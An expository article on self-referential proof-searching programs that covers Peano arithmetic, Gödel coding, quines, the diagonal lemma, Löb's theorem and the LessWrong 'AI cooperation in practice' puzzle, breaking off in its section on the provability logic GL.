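# Programs that prove facts about their own behaviour: self-reference, Löb's theorem and bounded proof search

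## Programs, formal proofs and self-reference

Programs that prove facts about their own behaviour search within a formal system of mathematics for a proof of some statement about their own output, then act on the result. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how arithmetic can express statements about proofs, and in 1938 Stephen Kleene showed that a program can always be written to use its own text. Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it on the discussion site LessWrong, combined these ideas in a 2010 post titled *AI cooperation in practice*, which poses the puzzle of what a certain program, A, returns. A searches every proof up to some enormous length for a proof that A returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it returns 0.

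Programs similar to A appear in decision theory, where a program chooses an action by proving what would follow from it, and in game theory, where two programs read each other's code before they move. They are also simple models of a system that must decide whether to rely on a successor.

### Peano arithmetic

A formal system consists of a language, a set of axioms and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The standard system for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has the symbol 0, the symbol s for "the next number after", the signs +, × and =, variables, and the logical terms "not", "if … then" and "for all". The number 2 is written s(s(0)).

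Some of PA's axioms fix the behaviour of the successor: 0 is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. Others define addition and multiplication step by step; those for addition are x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y). By induction, if a property holds of 0, and holds of s(x) whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. PA has one induction axiom for every property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a simple test of form decides whether a given text is one of them. The main rule of inference, modus ponens, derives ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ".

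A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. It proves its last line. Here is the core of a proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0), from the axiom x + s(y) = s(x + y).
2. s(0) + 0 = s(0), from the axiom x + 0 = x.
3. s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)), by putting the right side of line 2 for the left side within line 1.

A fully formal version spells out the logic of substitution and takes more lines, all equally dull.

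Checking a proof takes no insight. A checker compares each line with the patterns for axioms and rules, and because the list of lines is finite, the check always ends with a yes or no. The one method of finding a proof that works in every case is to check all texts in order of length. If φ has a proof, this search eventually finds it; if φ has none, the search never ends unless someone sets a limit. With an alphabet of b symbols there are bᵏ texts of length k, so the method is well defined in principle but hopeless in practice for all but tiny proofs. One commenter on *AI cooperation in practice* objected that A's output would depend on how good its prover was, and other readers answered that the prover's quality doesn't matter. The program tries every text up to a fixed length, so the choice of formal system determines which proofs the search covers.

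### Programs and proofs as numbers

PA has symbols for numbers but none for proofs or programs, so Gödel coded texts as numbers. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* follows his scheme. Each symbol gets a small code, such as 1 for 0, 2 for s, 3 for +, 4 for × and 5 for =. A text's number is the product of the first primes in order, one for each symbol, each raised to that symbol's code. The text "0=0" has the symbol codes 1, 5, 1, so its number is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number splits into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the text from the number. A proof is a list of texts, and the same method codes the list of their numbers as a single number.

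Facts about texts thereby become facts about numbers. In this scheme the variables have the numbers 2¹², 2¹⁴, 2¹⁶ and so on, so "n is the number of a variable" becomes "n = 2^(12+2y) for some y". The relation "n is the number of a proof whose last line has number m" requires a far longer formula of the same kind, written Prf(n, m). This formula exists because a mechanical test decides the relation, and the language of PA can express every such relation.

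A program is also a text, so it has a number too. A run of a program takes one more step. At any moment the state of the machine, meaning the contents of its memory and the place it has reached in the program, is a finite piece of data and therefore has a number. A finished run is a finite list of such states. The sentence "program p returns 1" then becomes:

There is a number r that codes a list of states in which the first is the starting state of p, each later state follows from the previous one by the rules of the machine, and the last is a halted state with output 1.

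PA proves every true sentence of this form. Suppose that p does return 1. Then some number r₀ codes its run. Confirming that r₀ codes a correct run is a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce every step, just as the three lines above reproduced 1 + 1 = 2. So PA proves that r₀ codes such a run, and one more step gives "there is a number r that codes such a run". This property of PA is called Σ₁-completeness. Tanaka notes in *Logic and Computation* that it holds for a whole range of arithmetical systems that extend a much weaker one.

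The guarantee has two limits. First, a proof that traces a run step by step is at least about as long as the run. A shorter proof may exist, but the argument doesn't provide one. Second, the guarantee covers only programs that halt. If p runs forever, "p never halts" can be true but have no proof in PA. If PA proved every true statement of this kind, we could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs.

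### Truth, provability and sentences about provability

Three claims about a sentence φ are easy to confuse. Let φ be the sentence ¬(0 = 0), "0 is not equal to 0", a standard contradiction abbreviated ⊥.

The claim that φ is true is a claim about numbers, and it is wrong.

The notation ⊢ φ means that φ has a proof in PA: some text exists that a proof checker would accept as a proof of φ. This is a claim about PA, made from outside it. Almost every mathematician would deny ⊢ ⊥, the claim that PA proves a contradiction.

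In the language of PA, □φ is short for the sentence "there is a number n such that Prf(n, m)", where m is the code number of φ. The sentence contains a numeral for m, but not φ itself. Like any other sentence of arithmetic, □φ may be true or false, and PA may or may not prove it.

PA's treatment of ⊥ shows how the three differ. PA refutes ⊥, because 0 = 0 follows from logic alone. But PA does not prove ¬□⊥, the sentence that no proof of ⊥ exists. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system at least as strong as PA, with a mechanical test for its axioms, cannot prove its own consistency. Someone outside the system can infer "PA has no proof of the opposite" from "0 = 0" because they take PA to prove only truths. That inference is not available inside PA. The distinction caused a lot of trouble in the discussion of Slepnev's puzzle. One commenter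 argued that because two programs would return the same value, the programs could prove it, and Slepnev replied that this confuses truth with provability.

A system is *sound* if every sentence it proves is true, and *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. Every sound system is consistent, since contradictions are never true, but a consistent system can be unsound. If PA is consistent, one example is PA with the added axiom □⊥. If this enlarged system were inconsistent, PA would prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a consistent PA. The enlarged system is therefore consistent, although its new axiom is false. It proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually halt, when in fact the search goes on forever.

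For a program that always halts, though, consistency is enough to ensure that an extension of PA proves nothing false about which number the program returns. Suppose a consistent extension of PA proved "p returns 1" when p in fact returns 0. By Σ₁-completeness it would also prove "p returns 0". PA proves that no program has two outputs, so the system would be inconsistent. Program A always halts, so this argument applies to it.

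A has to stop, so it can only search proofs up to some length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, measures this length in symbols rather than lines, because a single line could be too long for any physical computer to store. A program's *budget*, k, is the maximum proof length it searches. By analogy with the unbounded notation, ⊢ₖ φ is the outside claim that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and □ₖφ is the sentence of arithmetic that expresses this claim.

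The length of a proof depends on notation. In PA's official language, the numeral for 2430 consists of 2430 applications of s to 0. Critch therefore assumes a system that has binary numerals, in which writing the number k takes about log k symbols, and that lets a proof introduce abbreviations partway through. Neither feature changes which sentences have proofs.

Only finitely many texts have at most k symbols, so a finite search can determine whether □ₖφ is true, and PA can reproduce that search. PA therefore proves □ₖφ whenever it is true and refutes it whenever it is false, though the refutation may be much longer than k symbols. PA also proves the unbounded □φ whenever it is true, but it cannot always refute □φ when it is false, as the case φ = ⊥ showed.

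### The provability conditions

Nearly all reasoning about □ rests on three conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a complicated version of them in 1939, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the version used today is Martin Löb's modification.

| Name | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ | If PA proves φ, PA also proves that φ has a proof |
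| Distribution | ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | PA proves that modus ponens preserves provability |
| Inner necessitation | ⊢ □φ → □□φ | PA proves that if φ has a proof, then "φ has a proof" has one too |

Necessitation follows by the same argument as for halting programs, because □φ amounts to "the program that searches for a proof of φ halts", and PA proves all true sentences of that kind. Distribution holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ, and PA can verify that this always works. Proving inner necessitation requires carrying out the argument for necessitation inside PA. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* says this takes about a dozen pages of "tedious tinkering" and refers the reader to George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* (1993) for the details.

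The table omits two statements that PA does not prove in general. The first is φ → □φ, "if φ is true, then φ has a proof". Necessitation does not license this statement, because the rule only turns a proof of φ into a proof of □φ. The second is □φ → φ, "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", which is called a reflection principle. People who believe that PA is sound accept every instance of it, but PA proves only the instances described by Löb's theorem, the subject of the next section.

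Despite their name, the conditions are not specific to provability. An exercise in the same textbook is to show that the predicate "is the number of a sentence" satisfies all three. Any argument that uses only the conditions therefore holds for that predicate too, so proving something about an actual program requires a further fact about its search. When the search has a budget, each condition must also account for proof length in symbols. Critch shows, for instance, that using modus ponens to combine a proof of length *a* with one of length *b* gives a proof of length *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* is a constant.

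### How a program gets its own source

The lazy way for a program to obtain its own text is to open its own file. That is awkward for a program that is supposed to prove things about itself, because its behaviour then depends on what happens to be on the disk, and any theorem about it would need an assumption about the disk. A *quine* is a program that produces its own source code without reading it from anywhere. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word in 1979 in honour of the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The following example, in the language Python, comes from *Löb’s Theorem*, a paper on formalising self-reference in a proof language:

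```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

Line 1 stores a text template for the whole program under the name T. The template consists of the characters `T = `, a hole marked by `%s`, a line break (`\n`), and the program's second line. The percent sign in that second line is doubled in the template because Python's operation for filling holes turns a doubled sign into a single one.

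In line 2, `repr(T)` gives the template as a programmer would type it, in quotation marks and with the line break written as `\n`. Then `T % repr(T)` puts this quoted copy into the hole. The result is `T = ` followed by the quoted template, a line break and `print(T % repr(T))`. This is the program, character for character, and `print` outputs it.

A quine can reproduce its own text without storing an endless series of copies within copies. It stores a template, which is a copy of everything in the program except the template itself, and an instruction for putting the template back in. The same text is used twice, once as program text and once, inside quotation marks, as data.

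Nothing obliges the program to print the result. It can do whatever it likes with the text once it has it:

```
T = 'T = %s\nsource = T %% repr(T)\nprint(len(source))'
source = T % repr(T)
print(len(source))
```

This program prints 95, the number of characters in its own source code. One could replace the last line, in both the program and the template, with any other computation on `source`, including a search for proofs about it.

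Kleene's recursion theorem applies to any computable function Q of two inputs, the first of which is the text of a program. For each such Q, there is a program p that computes Q(p, y) on every input y. A programmer can therefore begin any program with "let `source` be the text of this program" and know that such a program exists.

The proof uses the same construction as a quine, but without having to handle quotation marks. For any text x of a program with two inputs, let s(x) be the text of the program "on input y, run x on the inputs x and y". Computing s(x) from x takes only simple text editing. Let n be the text of the program "on inputs x and y, compute Q(s(x), y)", and let p be s(n). Running p on y runs n on the inputs n and y, by the definition of s. The result is Q(s(n), y), by the definition of n, and this equals Q(p, y) because p is s(n).

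### The diagonal lemma

Sentences of arithmetic can refer to themselves by the same method. The *diagonal lemma* states that for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence G such that

⊢ G ↔ A(⌜G⌝),

where ⌜G⌝ is the numeral for the number of G. Informally, G means "the sentence G has property A". Rudolf Carnap published the first general version in 1934.

The construction needs a function that substitutes a formula's own number into the formula. Given a formula θ(x), write the numeral for its number in place of x, which gives the sentence θ(⌜θ⌝). Let e be the function that takes the number of θ to the number of θ(⌜θ⌝). Computing e is a matter of decoding, replacing and coding again, so e is computable and PA can prove each of its values. Now:

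1. Let β(x) be the formula A(e(x)).
2. Let G be the sentence β(⌜β⌝).
3. By the definition of β, the sentence G is A(e(⌜β⌝)).
4. By the definition of e, the value e(⌜β⌝) is the number of β(⌜β⌝), in other words the number of G. PA proves this equation, since it is the outcome of a finite calculation.
5. Hence ⊢ G ↔ A(⌜G⌝).

Strictly speaking, PA has no symbol for e and expresses it with a longer formula, but this makes no substantive difference. Raatikainen (2015) writes out the last steps in full with such a formula in *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*.

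Set side by side, the constructions match part for part:

| | Quine | Recursion theorem | Diagonal lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with a hole | the template T | the program n | the formula β |
| Quoted copy of it | `repr(T)` | n as an input | the numeral ⌜β⌝ |
| Operation that fills the hole | `T % repr(T)` | s | e |
| Result | the program's own source | p = s(n) | G = β(⌜β⌝) |

The similarity also came up in the comments on Slepnev's puzzle. One reader could not see how to turn the textbook sentence G, with its quantifiers, into a string of program code. The answer was to build the string directly by quining. Another commenter noted that this keeps the string small, which matters when proofs have a maximum length.

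The most famous application of the lemma uses the property "has no proof in PA" and yields a sentence G with ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA is sound, G is true, because a false G would have a proof and PA would have proved a falsehood. Since G is true, it has no proof. This is the simplest form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

The lemma applies only to properties that the language can express. Truth is the standard example of a property that it cannot express. If some formula expressed "is a true sentence of arithmetic", applying the lemma to its negation would produce a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. So there is no such formula, as Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s. Programs of the kind discussed here therefore work with provability, which the language of PA can express, and have no direct way to test for truth.

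The symbol ⊢ in the lemma also matters, because a program that searches for proofs in PA can use the equivalence of G and A(⌜G⌝) only if PA proves it. A weaker version of the lemma, which states only that G and A(⌜G⌝) are both true or both false, is enough for someone reasoning about PA from outside.

Programs with a budget need one refinement. Program A is really a family of programs, one for each k, and one would like a single theorem about all of them. Applying the lemma separately for every k gives endlessly many sentences with a separate proof for each. Critch uses a version with a parameter instead: for every formula F(x, k) there is a formula ψ(k) such that

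⊢ for all k, ψ(k) ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝, k).

The proof is almost the same, except that e now fills only the place of x and leaves the place of k open. Let β(x, k) be F(e(x), k) and let ψ(k) be β(⌜β⌝, k). The same steps then work with k as a parameter. One proof of fixed length therefore covers every budget, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, the number needed to write k down.

The number ⌜ψ⌝ belongs to a formula with an open place, and an open formula is neither provable nor unprovable for a particular budget. So F has to include writing the numeral for k into that place, which is again mechanical. For example, let F(x, k) be "the sentence obtained by writing the numeral for k into the open place of formula number x has no proof of at most k symbols". Then ψ(1000) is provably equivalent to the statement that ψ(1000) has no proof of at most 1000 symbols.

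### The code of program A

With all this in hand, program A is short:

```
k = ...                      # the budget
T = '...'                    # template of this whole program
source = T % repr(T)         # the text of this program
goal = returns_one(source)   # the PA sentence "this program returns 1"
```

for text in all_texts(k):    # every text of at most k symbols
    if is_proof(text, goal): # a correct PA proof with goal as last line?
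        return 1
return 0
```

The function `returns_one` takes the text of a program and encodes the claim that some run of this program ends with output 1 as a sentence of arithmetic. The function `is_proof` checks proofs. Both definitions are part of the program, since what A returns depends on them, so the template must include them too. In *AI cooperation in practice*, a page on the LessWrong wiki, Cousin it gives similar code in the style of JavaScript and also notes in its comments that the search uses the definitions of the other functions "known by quining". Slepnev's original budget was 3^^^^3, which is Knuth's arrow notation for a number far too large to write out in digits.

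A always halts. There are finitely many texts to try, and the checker finishes with each of them. The order in which A tries them makes no difference to the result. And PA can prove, from the code alone, that

A returns 1 ↔ □ₖ(A returns 1).

If A returns 1, a check has succeeded, because the only line that returns 1 comes after a successful check. Conversely, if a proof of at most k symbols exists, the loop reaches it or another one first, and A returns 1. This equivalence has the same form as those the diagonal lemma produces, with "has a proof of at most k symbols" as the property, but it comes from a program that someone could type in. The equivalence doesn't determine which value A returns. A returns 1 if there is a short enough proof that it returns 1, and 0 if there is none.

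## Löb's theorem and the program that looks for a proof of its own output

Let φ be the sentence "A returns 1". PA proves φ ↔ □ₖφ from A's code. Slepnev tentatively answered the puzzle by saying that A returns 1, having studied the subject for only four days. Readers of *AI cooperation in practice* gave several quicker arguments, some for 0 and some for 1.

### Quick arguments that fall short

A only checks texts and never runs itself. One reader thought that A would have to work out its own output in order to work out its own output, and so on until the budget ran out and it returned 0. This objection rules out only one kind of proof, a step-by-step trace of A's run. A trace of a successful run would have to include A's checking of that same trace, so it would have to be longer than itself. As Slepnev replied, the search can still find some other proof.

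The axioms and rules of PA determine which texts are proofs, so they also determine whether □ₖφ is true and what A outputs. Another reader held that 0 and 1 are equally valid answers, and compared the puzzle with the sentence "this statement is true", which one can call true or false without contradiction. The equivalence does permit both values, but it isn't the only fact about A. Similarly, 0 and 1 both solve x = x², but if x is the number of stars in the solar system, x is 1.

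The most interesting attempt concerned a sentence S that states "S is true if and only if S is provable". The reader who proposed it argued roughly as follows:

1. Suppose S is false.
2. No false statement has a proof, so S has no proof.
3. S is then neither true nor provable, so it is true if and only if it is provable.
4. That is exactly what S states, so S is true after all, which contradicts line 1.
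5. Hence S is true, and by its own content it is also provable.

Program A, the reader concluded, must return 1 for the same reason.

The weak point is line 2, ¬S → ¬□S. This is the contrapositive of the reflection principle □S → S. Someone who trusts PA can accept that principle from outside PA, but PA does not prove it in general. Slepnev objected that a system using line 2 would be assuming its own consistency. The reader agreed but maintained that the argument still shows, from outside PA, that S is true. But A's output depends only on which proofs exist in PA, and a true sentence, such as Gödel's G, may have no proof there.

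The argument also doesn't carry over to A, where lines 3 and 4 have no counterpart. S refers to its own truth, which the language of PA cannot express, whereas φ is equivalent to a statement about provability alone. If φ is false and has no proof, then φ ↔ □ₖφ holds and no contradiction follows.

### Henkin's question

When readers compared φ with sentences of this sort, Slepnev pointed them to a problem that the logician Leon Henkin posed in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1952. Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability in a formal system is provable or independent, meaning neither provable nor refutable. Such a sentence H satisfies ⊢ H ↔ □H. If A's search had no length limit, φ would be a sentence of this kind.

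According to Halbach and Visser's *The Henkin Sentence*, Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. He required only that the formula be provable in PA for a sentence's number exactly when PA proves the sentence itself. He found two formulas that meet this requirement, one with a provable Henkin sentence and the other with a refutable one.

Henkin suggested simpler examples, which are easy to restate as programs. The first program is like A, except that its checker accepts any text as a proof when the goal is "this program returns 1". The program returns 1 on its first try. PA can verify this, so the goal is a theorem, and the lenient checker never accepts a sentence that PA doesn't prove. The second program has the opposite exception, so its checker rejects every supposed proof of the program's own goal. This program never returns 1. PA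 can verify that too, so (if PA is consistent) the goal has no proof and the strict checker never rejects a theorem. Both checkers pass exactly the theorems of PA, yet the programs behave differently.

The readers who thought A's output depended on its prover were right about checkers like these. But Henkin didn't accept such examples as answers to his question. In a 1954 review he argued that Kreisel's first formula expresses "a is provable or is equal to q", which is a different proposition from "a is provable" even though it holds of the same sentences. He wanted to know about the standard formula, which describes an ordinary search with no exceptions.

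Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, proved that the sentence is provable in that case. He listed conditions that the standard provability formula meets and argued from those alone, without trying to define what it means for a formula to express provability. His first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and the referee suggested the more general theorem that now bears Löb's name. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

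The conditions exclude the strict checker, because its version of □ violates distribution. They also ensure that, with the standard formula, every sentence H satisfying ⊢ H ↔ □H is provable, however it is constructed. *Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (Halbach 2021) shows that the construction does matter with Kreisel's second formula, where one way of constructing the self-referring sentence yields a refutable sentence and the usual diagonal construction yields a provable one.

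### The proof of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ. Here φ can be any sentence of arithmetic.

The idea comes from a paradox that Löb describes at the end of his paper. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is C", where C is any sentence. Suppose B is true. Then C is true, because B states that C is true if B is. This shows that if B is true, C is true, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore C is true. In *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, which Slepnev's post linked to, Yudkowsky uses the argument to prove that Santa Claus exists.

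The arithmetic version of the argument replaces truth with provability. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if ψ has a proof, then φ". The paradoxical argument now stalls because PA cannot in general infer ψ from the supposition □ψ, and so cannot reach φ that way. But PA can carry out the argument inside the box to derive □φ, and the hypothesis □φ → φ then gives φ.

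In full, with every line a theorem of PA:

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | Logic, from 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Necessitation, from 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Distribution, from 3 |
| 5 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | Distribution |
| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Logic, from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | Inner necessitation |
| 8 | □ψ → □φ | Logic, from 6 and 7 |
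| 9 | □φ → φ | Hypothesis |
| 10 | □ψ → φ | Logic, from 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ψ | Logic, from 1 and 10 |
| 12 | □ψ | Necessitation, from 11 |
| 13 | φ | Modus ponens, from 10 and 12 |

Lines 1 to 8 hold for every φ, including false ones. The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 9. Line 10 is the sentence that ψ is equivalent to, so PA proves ψ at line 11. Necessitation applies only to theorems, so the proof must derive ψ with no open suppositions before it can move to line 12.

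Henkin's question is now a special case. If ⊢ H ↔ □H, then in particular ⊢ □H → H, so ⊢ H.

Löb's paper lists five conditions on provability, but Halbach and Visser point out that the three used here are enough. Inner necessitation, used at line 7, is the hardest to establish, and logicians have now checked that work by computer. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) report a complete proof of the second incompleteness theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Their version covers consistent arithmetical systems that have a mechanical test for axioms and are stronger than IΣ₁, a fragment of PA that restricts induction to simple properties.

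Earlier computer-checked proofs had either assumed some of the necessary facts or used a theory of finite sets in place of arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi showed that the required sentences hold in every structure that satisfies the axioms. The completeness theorem of first-order logic then implies that derivations of those sentences exist. This avoided writing out the derivations inside a formal system that is itself defined in Lean, which would have been too much work.

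### Why A returns 1

Now remove the budget from program A, so that it goes on checking texts until it finds a proof of φ, "A returns 1". As in the version with a budget, PA can show from the code that if φ has a proof, the search succeeds and A returns 1. So

⊢ □φ → φ.

This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, and the theorem gives ⊢ φ. So a proof that A returns 1 exists, the search finds one, and A returns 1. In the write-up on the LessWrong wiki, also titled *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev added the assumption that the checker proves only true statements. This assumption isn't needed for the unlimited search, because the program returns 1 if a proof exists.

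The proof consists of the thirteen lines above, preceded by the short argument from A's code that justifies line 9, all written out in the language of PA. It avoids the circularity that worried the first reader because it doesn't trace A's search. Critch's post *Open technical problem* informally compares the theorem to a self-fulfilling prophecy: if reasoners believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true, they will believe the prophecy. The comparison is almost literal for A, since finding a proof of φ causes A to return 1.

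Slepnev's original program has a budget, so analysing it also requires keeping track of proof lengths, but the answer is the same if the budget is large enough.

One of his readers raised a good objection to this use of the code. The statement "if there is a proof that the program returns 1, then it returns 1" is true of every program, because proofs are reliable, so it seems to reveal nothing about A in particular. Slepnev replied that the statement may be true of every program, but PA can *prove* it for A using A's code.

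Unlike A, the program Z just returns 0 without searching for a proof. The conditional "If PA proves that Z returns 1, then Z returns 1" is true because PA is sound and so does not prove that Z returns 1. But if PA proved this conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that Z returns 1. Since PA already proves that Z returns 0, it would be inconsistent. Z has no code that returns 1 when a proof is found, so the conditional can follow only from PA's soundness, which is not among PA's axioms.

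### False statements and the second incompleteness theorem

Löb's theorem applies even to plainly false statements, such as Yudkowsky's example, 1 + 2 = 5. Most people would readily accept the conditional "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5" because they trust PA. By Löb's theorem, though, PA proves this conditional only if it proves 1 + 2 = 5, which a consistent PA does not. Since PA refutes 1 + 2 = 5, the conditional is equivalent, within PA, to the statement that 1 + 2 = 5 has no proof in PA. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove that 1 + 2 = 5 is unprovable.

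Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows by letting φ be the contradiction ⊥:

1. Suppose PA proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥.
2. By logic, ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥.
3. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ ⊥.

So if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. The textbook *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) gives this derivation with 0 = 1 in place of ⊥. The proof of Löb's theorem above does not use Gödel's result, so a course can teach Löb's theorem first, as *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) suggests.

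In 1933 Gödel observed that a consistent system containing arithmetic cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ, because proving it for a false equation would amount to proving the system's own consistency. This left open which instances the system can prove. Löb later showed that it proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ. These instances are trivial, because any implication that ends in φ follows from φ.

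*Löb's theorem and computer programs* (Sevilla Molina, 2016) divides the instances of □φ → φ into three groups. If PA proves φ, it proves □φ → φ. If PA refutes φ, then a proof of □φ → φ would yield a proof that φ is unprovable, and hence that PA is consistent. If PA neither proves nor refutes φ, it cannot prove □φ → φ either. An example is the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a true statement of combinatorics that Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed in 1977 to be unprovable in PA. PA also cannot prove that if it proves this theorem, the theorem is true.

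Sevilla Molina adds that Löb's theorem and Gödel's are equivalent. To derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's, suppose ⊢ □φ → φ and add ¬φ to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□φ, which means that PA has no proof of φ. But PA has a proof of φ exactly when adding ¬φ leads to a contradiction, and the enlarged system can prove this too. It therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so PA proves φ.

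A reader of Slepnev's post worried that the trick could prove anything, even 2 = 3. Slepnev answered that PA cannot supply line 9 for 2 = 3. The reader then tried to do without that line, using a sentence ψ such that ψ ↔ (□ψ → 2 = 3). The reader argued that if ψ were false, □ψ would be true, so ψ would be false but provable, which is impossible. Therefore ψ is true. The reader then claimed that this argument proves ψ, so □ψ is also true, and 2 = 3 follows.

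This is the same mistake as in the argument about S, and Slepnev told the reader that it was very common. "False but provable" is impossible only if PA is reliable, so the argument for ψ works from outside PA but is not a proof in PA. Because PA refutes 2 = 3, this ψ is provably equivalent to ¬□ψ, so it is a Gödel sentence, true but unprovable in PA.

### Why the same trick doesn't give 2

On the wiki, Slepnev worked through a version of the program with more possible outputs. In outline:

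```
if proves("this program returns 1", k): return 1
if proves("this program returns 2", k): return 2
if proves("this program returns 3", k): return 3
return 0
```

This program also returns 1 when k is large enough. One reader asked why the same argument couldn't show that it returns 2. The diagonal lemma also gives a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence has a proof, the program returns 2", and lines 1 to 8 still hold with 2 in place of 1.

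Line 9 does not. Write φ₁ for "this program returns 1" and φ₂ for "this program returns 2", and leave the budget out of the notation. The search for a proof of φ₁ comes first, and its success ends the run, so PA proves □φ₁ → φ₁ from the code. The program reaches its second line only if the first search fails. For 2, the code therefore yields only

(¬□φ₁ ∧ □φ₂) → φ₂.

To obtain □φ₂ → φ₂, PA would also have to prove □φ₂ → ¬□φ₁, that a proof of φ₂ excludes a proof of φ₁. PA does prove φ₂ → ¬φ₁, since the program cannot return both numbers, and necessitation and distribution turn this into □φ₂ → □¬φ₁. But □¬φ₁ means that "the program does not return 1" has a proof, while ¬□φ₁ means that "the program returns 1" has none. An inconsistent system would prove both sentences, so PA would have to prove its own consistency to exclude that case, which it cannot do by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.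 If the proof search is bounded, PA could in principle confirm that no contradiction has a short proof by checking every short text, but the resulting proof would be far too long for the program to find.

The program returns 1 rather than 2 only because of the order of its lines. If you swap the first two, it returns 2 by the same argument.

Slepnev originally thought of a program with no such order. It goes through all proofs up to some large length, and as soon as it finds a proof that it returns some number, it returns that number. He called this problem "way more crazy" than the one he posted. He didn't know what the program would return, and thought the answer might depend on how the proof checker was implemented.

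For every number n, as for 2 above, the code gives PA only a qualified premise: if a proof that the program returns n comes before any proof that it returns a different number, then it returns n. Dropping the qualification requires consistency, so the argument through Löb's theorem doesn't start for any n. The premise also depends on the order in which the program goes through proofs, which made no difference to A.

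The same sensitivity to order appears in work that goes back to J. Barkley Rosser's improvement of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (Assadi and Salehi, 2020) defines a sentence as Rosser-provable if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller number proves its negation. In a consistent system, the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the ordinary theorems, but self-referring sentences behave differently under the two definitions. Under the standard definition, all sentences equivalent to their own unprovability are provably equivalent to one another. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay showed in 1979 that whether this also holds for Rosser provability depends on how one constructs the provability formula, as *Extensional Independence* (2025) recounts. Their theorem concerns sentences that deny their own provability, so it doesn't determine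 what Slepnev's program returns, but it makes his suspicion reasonable.

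## Provability logic: working out what a self-referring program returns

Program A needed a thirteen-line proof, and the program that looks for 1 and then for 2 needed a separate argument. Provability logic replaces such arguments with a calculation short enough to do by hand. It keeps only the logical connectives and the box from arithmetic, which is enough to work out what many self-referring programs return. The proof searches in this section have no length limit.

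### The axioms and rules of GL

The standard provability logic is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain letters such as p and q, the constants ⊤ (a trivial truth) and ⊥, the usual connectives, and □. It has three kinds of axiom, in which the letters may stand for any formulas:

- all tautologies of ordinary logic, such as p → (q → p);
- distribution, □(p → q) → (□p → □q);
- Löb's axiom, □(□p → p) → □p.

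The two rules are modus ponens and necessitation.

Löb's axiom is Löb's theorem stated inside the system: if "□p → p" has a proof, then so does p. PA proves every instance of it, because the proof of Löb's theorem can be formalized in PA.

The list omits inner necessitation, □p → □□p. Some presentations, including *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (2014), make it an axiom, but it follows from the others. Let q be p ∧ □p.

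1. □q → □p, because q implies p.
2. p → (□q → q). Given p and □q, line 1 supplies □p, and p and □p together make q.
3. □p → □(□q → q), by necessitation and distribution from line 2.
4. □(□q → q) → □q, which is Löb's axiom.
5. □q → □□p, because q implies □p.

Lines 3, 4 and 5 together give □p → □□p.

GL also lacks the reflection principle □p → p, and adding it as an axiom would make GL inconsistent. For any p, necessitation would give □(□p → p), Löb's axiom would then give □p, and reflection would give p.

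### Solovay's completeness theorem

To apply GL to arithmetic, choose a sentence of arithmetic for each letter and replace □ with PA's provability formula. Every formula F then becomes a sentence of arithmetic, F*. Call each such choice a reading. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that

GL ⊢ F if and only if PA ⊢ F* for every reading.

One direction is easy. Under every reading the axioms become theorems of PA, and the two rules lead from theorems to theorems.

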